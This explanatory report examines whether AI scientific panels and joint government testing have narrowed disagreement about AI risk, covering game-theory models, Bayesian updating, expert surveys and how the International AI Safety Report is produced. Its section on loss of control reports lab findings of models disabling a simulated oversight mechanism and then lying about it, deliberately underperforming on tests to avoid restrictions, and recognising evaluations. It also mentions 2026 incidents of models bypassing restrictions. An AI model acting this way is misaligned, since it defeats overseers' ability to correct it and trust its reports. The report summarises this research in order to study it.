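# Have AI scientific panels and joint testing narrowed disagreement about AI risk?

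## What are the AI science panels and joint tests for?

Governments and AI developers disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause severe harm, and since 2023 governments have set up several bodies to provide shared evidence. Two of these, the International AI Safety Report and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, are scientific panels that assess existing research for governments but do not make policy. The first grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, and the United Nations established the second in 2025. Government institutes also test AI models. Some test them jointly, and some test them before developers release them.

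People hoped, in large part, that the panels and joint tests would narrow belief gaps about AI risk. A belief gap is the difference between two actors' risk estimates for the same harm. An actor's risk estimate is how likely and how severe it believes a given harm from AI to be, whether expressed in numbers or words.

### Why a belief gap matters

A purely self-interested actor pays for a safety measure if the harm it expects to avert is larger than the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure costs $1 billion and halves the probability of a $100 billion harm. Two governments can both calculate correctly and still decide differently, because one that puts the probability at 10 percent expects to avert $5 billion in harm and pays, while one that puts it at 1 percent expects to avert $500 million and does not.

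*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) models this reasoning as a game with many players. Each player has an endowment b and can give a fraction c of it to a common safety effort. If enough players contribute, nobody loses more than they contributed. If too few do, each player expects to keep b(1 − rm) minus anything it contributed, where r is the perceived risk of bad consequences and m is their perceived magnitude, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A player whose contribution would decide the outcome compares b(1 − c) with b(1 − rm), and gains by contributing only if rm exceeds c. A player that perceives no risk therefore never gains by contributing, however small the contribution.

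A player whose contribution would not decide the outcome does better by keeping its money, whatever it believes about the danger. This is free-riding, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists it among the reasons cooperation on AI safety fails. A state or company that sincerely thinks the risk is low has much the same effect on others, because it benefits from the protection they pay for and adds little to it. However, better evidence may sway an actor that doubts the danger, while it does little to sway one that already accepts the danger and is content to let others pay.

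How much a change in beliefs about AI risk would help rivals cooperate depends on what else they believe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) starts from the premise that a serious effort to coordinate is unlikely where the risk appears very low. In its worked example, two rivals put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more and the value of winning the AI race at no more than 1.5. Cooperation between them is stable as long as neither rates its chance of winning by defecting at 74 percent or higher. Valuing cooperation at 1 and defeat at 0 reproduces that figure, since 1 ÷ (0.9 × 1.5) is about 0.74. On the same assumptions, cutting the risk estimate from 10 percent to 1 percent lowers the threshold only to about 67 percent, and a small rise in a rival's confidence of winning would weaken cooperation just as much.

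Rivalry can also keep states racing to build AI when they agree that the risk is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state has a threshold for how much harm losing control of AI would have to cause before it would switch from racing to pausing, provided that the other state paused too. When the harm to each state is below its threshold, both race. They may race even if both accept that doing so will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's head start more.

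The timing of evidence may also matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Beyond a certain level of capability, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Equally advanced firms pause if they are only slightly past the safe level, but race if they are far past it. If real firms behave at all like this, evidence that convinces them late may not change what they do.

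These are models whose authors chose the payoffs. They support the limited claim that closing a belief gap removes one obstacle to cooperation but leaves others in place.

The case for building shared evidence predates the bodies that now supply it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists the belief that safety risks can be ignored among the misconceptions that block cooperation. It adds that it helps if each party knows what the others believe, because its expectations of them become steadier. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) applied the argument to experts, arguing that their disagreement was hindering collective action and that consensus within an internationally representative group of them could be a promising first step.

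### How far apart the actors stand

Scientists clearly disagreed about AI risk in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who now leads or co-leads both scientific panels, put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent. In a survey that year of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites both figures, along with an estimate of 10 to 25 percent for a civilisation-scale catastrophe from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic. The paper argues for a kind of ban, and it collects alarmed statements rather than a cross-section of opinion.

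Developers also disagree about what to do. In November 2026, The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* described executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX as urging a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed.

Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) reports that governments at the 2023 summit, including China, agreed in a common text that AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk. The word "potentially" is compatible with almost any probability. By September 2026, governments disagreed sharply on policy. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while more than 20 countries signed an open letter on keeping AI under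 human control and asked UN members to explore a new international institution. A government could consider the risk grave and still reject an international scheme, so these policy differences are weak evidence about how large each government thinks the risk is.

### The panels and the institutes

The governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023. Bengio chairs the report, whose first edition appeared in January 2025 and second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. Its mandate is to synthesise research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and it makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. An Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments and international bodies, comments on drafts but does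 not approve them. Australia's nominee was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*. The nominating bodies for 2026 were the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the UN and 29 countries, including China but not the United States.

The UN panel has a broader subject and a more political origin. World leaders agreed in 2024 to create it, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, established it and set its rules. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive",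 and they may add shorter thematic briefs. Their remit excludes military AI. Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Tony Oweke, who earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies last only if they balance scientific credibility against political legitimacy.

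The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) brings together government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco that November. In their 2024 mission statement, issued under the group's earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, they describe themselves as technical organisations. China attended the Bletchley summit and nominates an expert to the Report, but it did not join the Network. The United States is a member of the Network but does not nominate an expert to the Report.

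Two members matter most for testing new models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, coordinates the Network and supplies part of the Report's secretariat. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The US institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, MeriTalk reports. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. In 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is small for the job, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press story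 in N+.

### Assessing research, comparing tests, and testing before release

Panel members read existing research and judge how strong it is, but they don't produce new measurements. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Other people ran those tests, and the panel presents such results alongside the rest of the evidence for readers in any country. Both panels draw on much the same research and share a leader, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations would be.

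In a joint testing exercise, institutes from several countries test the same models to compare and improve their methods, so what they learn is mostly about testing. Two competent teams can give the same model different scores because they used different settings, marked its answers by different rules, or put different amounts of effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Network's first guidance on best practice, which covers these sources of mismatch. Without such work, two governments with different results might not know whether they disagree about the model or only about the test.

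Pre-deployment testing measures what a particular model can do before it is released to the public. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, says that developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can examine the model's capabilities and not just its refusals. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. One test, DualChem, consists of 600 expert-written chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. It measures how much a model helps with work that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of roughly 30 models reached about 67 percent accuracy. Such a score needs interpretation before it can serve as a risk estimate, because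 making a weapon takes more than answering chemistry questions.

The categories overlap slightly. For example, NIST records that the US and UK institutes have conducted a pre-deployment test together. The categories differ most in who sees the results. The panels publish for everyone, whereas pre-deployment test results go first to the developer and the testing government, and sometimes to nobody else. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. A secret finding of danger might raise the US government's risk estimate but no other government's, which would widen the disagreement between them.

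### Timeline

- November 2023: Governments meeting at Bletchley Park commission the International AI Safety Report.
- May 2024: The United States announces the Network at the Seoul summit.
- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- November 2024: The Network holds its first meeting and presents findings from its first joint testing exercise, according to a fact sheet from NIST.
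- January 2025: The first International AI Safety Report appears.
- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly establishes its scientific panel.
- November 2025: Between full editions of the Report, Bengio (2025), in *Second Key Update*, covers technical safeguards and risk management.
- December 2025: The Network adopts its present name and the United Kingdom becomes coordinator, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports.
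- 3 February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report appears, on the date that PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) gives, shortly before a summit in India.
- 3 March 2026: The UN panel meets for the first time.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 1 July 2026: The UN panel releases its Preliminary Report, which the United Nations (2026) describes as groundwork for a comprehensive report in 2027.
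- August 2026: The White House finalises a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but does not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
- 21 September 2026: The UN panel issues its first thematic brief, on the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents; the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announces it.
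- September 2026: The United States and China agree to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents.
- 23 November 2026: The UN and Barbados hold a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close Secretary-General António Guterres asks member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports.

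## How can we tell whether a report or test changed a risk estimate?

When people say that a report or a test had an effect on a government, they may mean anything from a footnote to a new law. Five levels of effect are worth keeping apart:

1. Citation: someone refers to the document.
2. Endorsement: an actor signs the document, welcomes it or otherwise supports it.
3. Restatement: an actor presents a finding from the document as its own view.
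4. Changed estimate: an actor states a risk estimate that differs from the one it stated before.
5. Changed decision: an actor does something about AI that it would not otherwise have done.

An effect at one level doesn't imply an effect at the next. For example, a government can raise its risk estimate without changing its policy, and it can also change its policy while its estimate stays the same.

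### Why citation, endorsement and restatement prove little

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report in the second sentence of its introduction, as a catalogue of threats ranging from biased algorithms to loss of control over AI. The researchers evidently found the Report useful, but the citation doesn't show whether reading it made any of them think AI was more dangerous. They study AI risk for a living and probably had firm views already.

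Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent can sincerely endorse the same statement about it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a Harvard book talk whether they agreed with the same sentence. Before the talk, 93 percent of the 89 people who completed both of their surveys agreed, but 43 percent of the 89 put the probability of extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, below 40 percent. Governments may also endorse a text because its wording is vague or because refusing would be awkward.

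A politician's restatement of a panel's finding is better evidence of what she believes, but politicians seldom attach a probability to what they say. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional roundtable that April. One member was alarmed that federal workers may be giving chatbots sensitive data, another asked about AI-generated pornography that uses real people's likenesses, and a third worried that AI systems might block lethal military action on moral grounds. None of these remarks contains an estimate that anyone could compare with a later one. *What Washington Says About AGI* tries to get around this by using one language model to collect the public statements of every member of Congress and another to score how concerned each member is about existential risk, but it warns that the results are subjective and noisy. A politician may also repeat a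 panel's finding because it supports a policy she already wanted.

A changed number is better evidence, although a government can misstate its estimate to gain something in a negotiation.

### What the same evidence does to two different estimates

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which evidence should move an estimate. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

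new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless for judging the claim, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the claim. For example, a test that finds no danger may count against the claim that an AI system is dangerous.

Suppose actor A puts the probability of some harm at 2 percent and actor B puts it at 30 percent. Both then see a test result with a likelihood ratio of 5, which multiplies their odds by 5. A's odds were 2 to 98, or about 0.020, and become about 0.102. Dividing 0.102 by 1.102 gives a probability of about 9 percent. B's odds were 30 to 70, or about 0.43, and become about 2.14, which is a probability of about 68 percent.

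Both actors reasoned correctly and both moved in the same direction, but the gap between them grew from 28 percentage points to 59. B's odds were 21 times A's before the test and are still 21 times A's after it, since the rule multiplied both by 5. Stronger evidence of the same kind has these effects:

| Likelihood ratio | A's estimate | B's estimate | Gap in percentage points | B's odds ÷ A's odds |
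|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 2% | 30% | 28 | 21 |
| 5 | 9% | 68% | 59 | 21 |
| 10 | 17% | 81% | 64 | 21 |
| 114 | 70% | 98% | 28 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 99.8% | 4 | 21 |

The gap keeps widening until the likelihood ratio is a little over 10, and it returns to its original size only at about 114. Few single findings are that strong, but several weaker ones can together reach that ratio, because the likelihood ratios of independent findings multiply. Three findings with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 1,000.

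A report or test can therefore change estimates without narrowing the gap between them, and a wider gap is not always a worse result. In the earlier example, a $1 billion measure that halves the probability of a $100 billion harm is worth buying for anyone who puts that probability above 2 percent. A starts at exactly 2 percent, the break-even point, and has no reason to pay. At 9 percent, A expects the measure to avert about $4.6 billion in harm and is willing to pay, as B was all along. A and B now agree about whether to pay, even though the gap between their estimates has doubled.

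All this assumes that A and B interpret the result the same way. If A distrusts the tester, A's likelihood ratio is closer to 1 and A's estimate hardly changes. A and B may also start with different assumptions, or priors, that no test addresses. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents with identical priors must reach the same estimate if their estimates and rationality are common knowledge. The paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and adds that agents may struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge. This is especially hard for rival governments, since each has reasons to doubt what the other says it believes.

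### Surveys that ask the same people twice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the closest thing to an ongoing measurement of beliefs about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute uses it to regularly survey AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. Experts disagree a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between individuals and the rest to each person's uncertainty.

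*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares the forecasts of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists assigned probabilities to levels on a scale of how much AI would affect society by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast.

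The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. This is good evidence that informed people's expectations can shift within a year. But the question was about impact, which can be good or bad, and 57.5 percent of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, against 42 percent of the public. The institute doesn't say why people's expectations changed. The second International AI Safety Report and several new AI models came out between the two surveys.

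For risk itself, only a baseline estimate exists so far. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people alive within five years. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives the median expert's answer for the period to 2100 as 2 percent if AI progress is slow to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. Anyone who repeats the question will need to keep both conditions, because an expert's overall estimate can change when only her forecast of AI progress has changed. For example, an expert who holds exactly those two figures, considers only those two scenarios and thinks them equally likely has an overall estimate of 6 percent. If a new model convinces her that rapid progress is four times as likely as slow progress, her overall estimate rises to 8.4 percent, although she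 has not changed her mind about how dangerous either scenario would be.

The estimates being compared must also refer to the same harm. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their experts gave an average probability of 21.5 percent that dangerous AI capabilities would cause one within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. Treating these numbers as a time series would suggest large changes of opinion that never happened.

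Saeri and colleagues questioned the same experts three times. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts who took part between September and November 2025, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. After the final round, they still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, most of all for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend. Reading one another's reasons left this disagreement, which matters most for safety spending, largely unchanged. However, the researchers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which made it easier not to revise them.

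Longer arguments have also changed risk estimates little. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments over four months, but neither group materially changed the other's views. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) describes a smaller and more intensive attempt, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks of 2023 reading, forecasting and debating. The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six credited the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public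 after the release of GPT-4, a change unrelated to the debate.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was what an outside evaluator would find when testing whether AI models could act autonomously. They expected the answer to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average across the possible answers. That small reduction is discouraging for anyone who hopes testing will settle the argument, though the estimate comes from 22 people and predates most government testing.

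People who change their minds may not report it clearly. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

The Harvard talk raised its audience's average risk estimate, but it also opened a gap between people who were more and less familiar with the subject. The speaker was Nate Soares, a co-author of the study, who argues that unimpeded AI development would probably end in extinction. After the talk, the mean estimate rose from about 51 to 57 percent, although 61 percent of people gave the same answer as before. Among those who had heard little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates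 and two lowered them. Familiarity with the subject had no significant link to people's estimates before the talk, but afterwards the more familiar people gave lower ones. Kestin and Soares caution that the audience chose to come and may have felt pressure to agree. They had no comparison group, and they asked again the same evening, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Their paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which measures the evidence that the audience shifted upward, not the evidence that AI is dangerous.

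### Surveys of officials

Nobody appears to have polled the same officials before and after a scientific panel's report or a joint testing exercise. In the closest substitute, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. The share who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent, and the share who expected them to be positive fell from 37 to 22 percent.

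Chance alone would produce much smaller differences between samples of that size. But because the two samples were independent, the survey can show that opinion moved, not which officials changed their minds. More than half of the officials also said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. A report may give such officials a first estimate instead of changing an old one, so a before-and-after survey would need to record "don't know" as a separate answer.

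National security officials have given numerical estimates in one survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). It covered 111 practitioners, 87 percent of whom work or have worked for the US government. Their median probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. The odds at the top of that range are 17 times those at the bottom, so people in one country's security community are almost as far apart as A and B. The survey has no earlier wave to compare with. It was also open from 30 April to 15 July 2026, during a series of new model releases and government actions, so early and late respondents were reacting to different news.

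Better data is feasible because pollsters can already reach many policymakers and could ask them about AI risk. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the polling firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. The published figures cover whether they rely on AI when forming opinions. In the survey, 27 percent said it informs their perspective, up from 17 percent in 2025.

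### Finding the cause of a change

Even when an estimate or a decision changes after a report appears, something else may have caused the change. The local officials became more pessimistic before governments had commissioned the International AI Safety Report. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is the obvious possible cause, though Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. Because a 20-point shift in a year can coincide with a product launch, a shift of that size after a panel's report is weak evidence that the report caused it.

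Incidents can have the same effect. In July and August 2026, AI companies and the UK AISI disclosed cases in which AI models had bypassed their restrictions and acted against real systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that a House subcommittee then asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The incidents are enough to explain both decisions.

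An election can change policy without changing risk estimates. In the local survey, Republican and Democratic officials held similar views of what AI would do, but in 2023, 84 percent of the Democrats and 68 percent of the Republicans supported regulation. Lobbying can change policy too, since competition gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules. Policy can also change when an actor becomes willing to accept more or less risk. Of the security practitioners who answered both questions, 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. A government in that position could change its policy after revising either its risk estimate or the level of risk it accepts.

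It is hard to trace a changed decision to a particular report or test. On 12 June 2026, four months after the second International AI Safety Report, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Report might have contributed to that decision, but so might the models' own capabilities, official tests or trade policy, and the timing doesn't show which did.

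A randomized experiment could show whether a report or test changed a risk estimate. A pollster would ask several hundred officials for the probability of a particular harm by a particular date, brief a randomly chosen half of them on a panel's findings, and then ask everyone again. Outside news would reach both halves, so any difference between them beyond chance would be due to the briefing. In a similar effort, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, partly to learn how exposure to safety arguments shifts their views.

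Without such an experiment, the case for crediting a report is strongest when an actor stated an estimate beforehand and then changed it for the harm the report covers but not for others, while similar actors who had not seen the report kept their estimates the same. It also helps if the actor cites the report as its reason, though officials also like to cite a respected report to support a decision they have already made.

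## How does the International AI Safety Report reach its findings?

As chair of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio chose its writers and made the final decisions on its text, and no government could block any of the wording. How much a reader should learn from the report depends partly on who held these powers.

### From commission to publication

As host of the Bletchley summit, Britain commissioned Bengio to deliver the Report. It has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing a secretariat until the Report has a long-term international home (UK government, 2025). In the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) writes that Britain's agreement to give the scientists complete independence mattered to him.

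The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for the first report. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar one for the 2026 edition. The main steps are:

1. The chair decides the scope. The Expert Advisory Panel can advise on it, as it did for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).
2. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts.
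3. The panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society comment on a full draft.
4. The writers adopt the comments they consider appropriate. The panel gives technical feedback only.
5. If panel members disagree, the chair and secretariat look for consensus. If they can't find it, the chair decides. Under the 2024 rules, a member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

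Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition has an appendix of dissenting views. This is only weak evidence that the panel agreed, because a member can dissent in a footnote or decide that a public objection isn't worth the trouble.

A country's place on the panel is weak evidence of what its government believes. In 2025 the United States nominated a Commerce Department official, whose comments may reflect government policy, while China nominated a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose comments may not. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list states that panel members will promote the findings in their own countries, but this task falls to the nominees and doesn't commit their governments to anything.

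The AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the 2026 edition. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition, but no major Chinese developer reviewed the 2026 edition. However, two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers for both editions.

A yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly. Work on the first edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3, than for earlier models, so Bengio added a note asking readers to take them into account. In *First Key Update* (2025), published that October, he writes that shorter reports are issued between editions because AI is changing so fast. The update covers new capabilities and what they imply for biological risk, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. The *Second Key Update*, which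 followed in November, says that the effectiveness of safeguards is often uncertain. The 2026 edition covers the subjects of both updates again, using evidence published before December 2025.

### How the UN climate panel does it

The UK government said in 2024 that practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the Report's guiding principles. But the Report leaves out the IPCC's best-known step, in which governments approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists who wrote the full chapters attend, and any change must stay consistent with those chapters, which governments accept as a whole.

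Line-by-line approval makes a finding hard for governments to disown, because each of them has agreed to the sentence. It can also make the finding more convincing. When an oil-exporting government accepts a sentence about the harm from burning oil, outsiders have more reason to believe it than if climate scientists alone had written it. But one determined government can hold out for weaker wording, and the process is slow. A full IPCC assessment takes several years, and an AI assessment that took as long would describe systems that were no longer in use.

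The AI Report has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Governments cannot dilute it, and the 2026 edition came out about two months after its cut-off for evidence. However, governments are not committed to its findings. When the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, it was not withdrawing an earlier approval, and the writers did not need its consent. Independence from governments also protects the text only from government influence. Sceptical states do not vote on the text, so readers who think Bengio is too worried about AI, or who distrust Britain's role, do not have that reassurance.

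The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which a council of member states could amend the UN panel's reports, with each amendment needing a two-thirds majority. The council would aim to approve the final text by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough. This would stop a single state from blocking a finding, although outvoted states could disown it.

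### What the 2026 edition says about three severe harms

Bengio and colleagues treat biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as separate risks, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

AI models have become much better at the knowledge work involved in making a biological weapon, but the International AI Safety Report leaves open how much closer this brings anyone to having one. In one study, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of experts at finding faults in virology lab procedures. Researchers have also run uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Earlier uplift studies found no effect or a small one that was generally not statistically significant. A more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

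The clearest case of evidence becoming stronger between editions of the International AI Safety Report concerns whether AI helps people make weapons. The report still calls the evidence of such help in the real world "mixed" and calls for larger studies. Laws and treaties limit realistic experiments, so researchers often measure help with harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments keep some of the relevant data secret. Someone who wants a weapon also needs equipment and controlled materials, and experts disagree about how hard these still are to get. The report says it is unclear whether existing tests overstate or understate the danger.

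The International AI Safety Report expresses the most confidence about cyberattacks, citing "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Since the report's first edition, evidence of real attacks has emerged and AI systems have become better at finding software flaws.

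The International AI Safety Report expresses much less certainty about whether AI has made cyberattacks worse overall. A rise in recorded attacks could mean that attackers have better tools or that defenders are detecting more of the attacks. AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies and security firms, whose reports rarely show that AI caused a trend.

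The executive summary also overstates one result. It says that an AI agent in a competition found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". According to the chapter on cyberattacks, the agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, along with some others. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities real software contains, so no competition could show what percentage of them an agent found.

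The writers knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish without human help. The incidents of summer 2026 happened too late to be included in this edition.

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Such a scenario would require systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The report judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities.

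Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. In one experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In others, models scored lower on ability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Models did not consistently behave this way outside the laboratory, and even in experiments they typically failed in basic ways or got caught.

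Since the first edition, researchers have found more evidence of deception and of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. These findings give somewhat more reason to take loss of control seriously. They also make test results harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. The International AI Safety Report concludes that there is not enough evidence to tell whether today's behaviour would grow into a real loss of control, and that expert opinion on the likelihood of that outcome "varies greatly".

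The second edition is also narrower in scope. It leaves out the first edition's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable AI. Readers may find it more alarming than the first simply because it covers fewer other subjects.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. If governments act early, they may lock in rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger.

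The report attributes the dilemma partly to gaps in the science, since developers can't reliably predict or explain what their models will do. Developers also keep much of what they know to themselves. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Legislation can take years, while models improve from month to month.

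Two governments can accept this whole account and still make opposite decisions. Take the earlier example of a $1 billion measure that halves the probability of a $100 billion harm. Suppose a study due in a year will settle whether the harm is coming, and a tenth of the risk falls within that year. For actor B, who puts the probability at 30 percent, waiting adds $1.5 billion in expected harm. That is more than the measure costs, so B should act now. For actor A, who puts it at 2 percent, waiting adds only $100 million in expected harm and will probably save the $1 billion cost of the measure, so A should wait.

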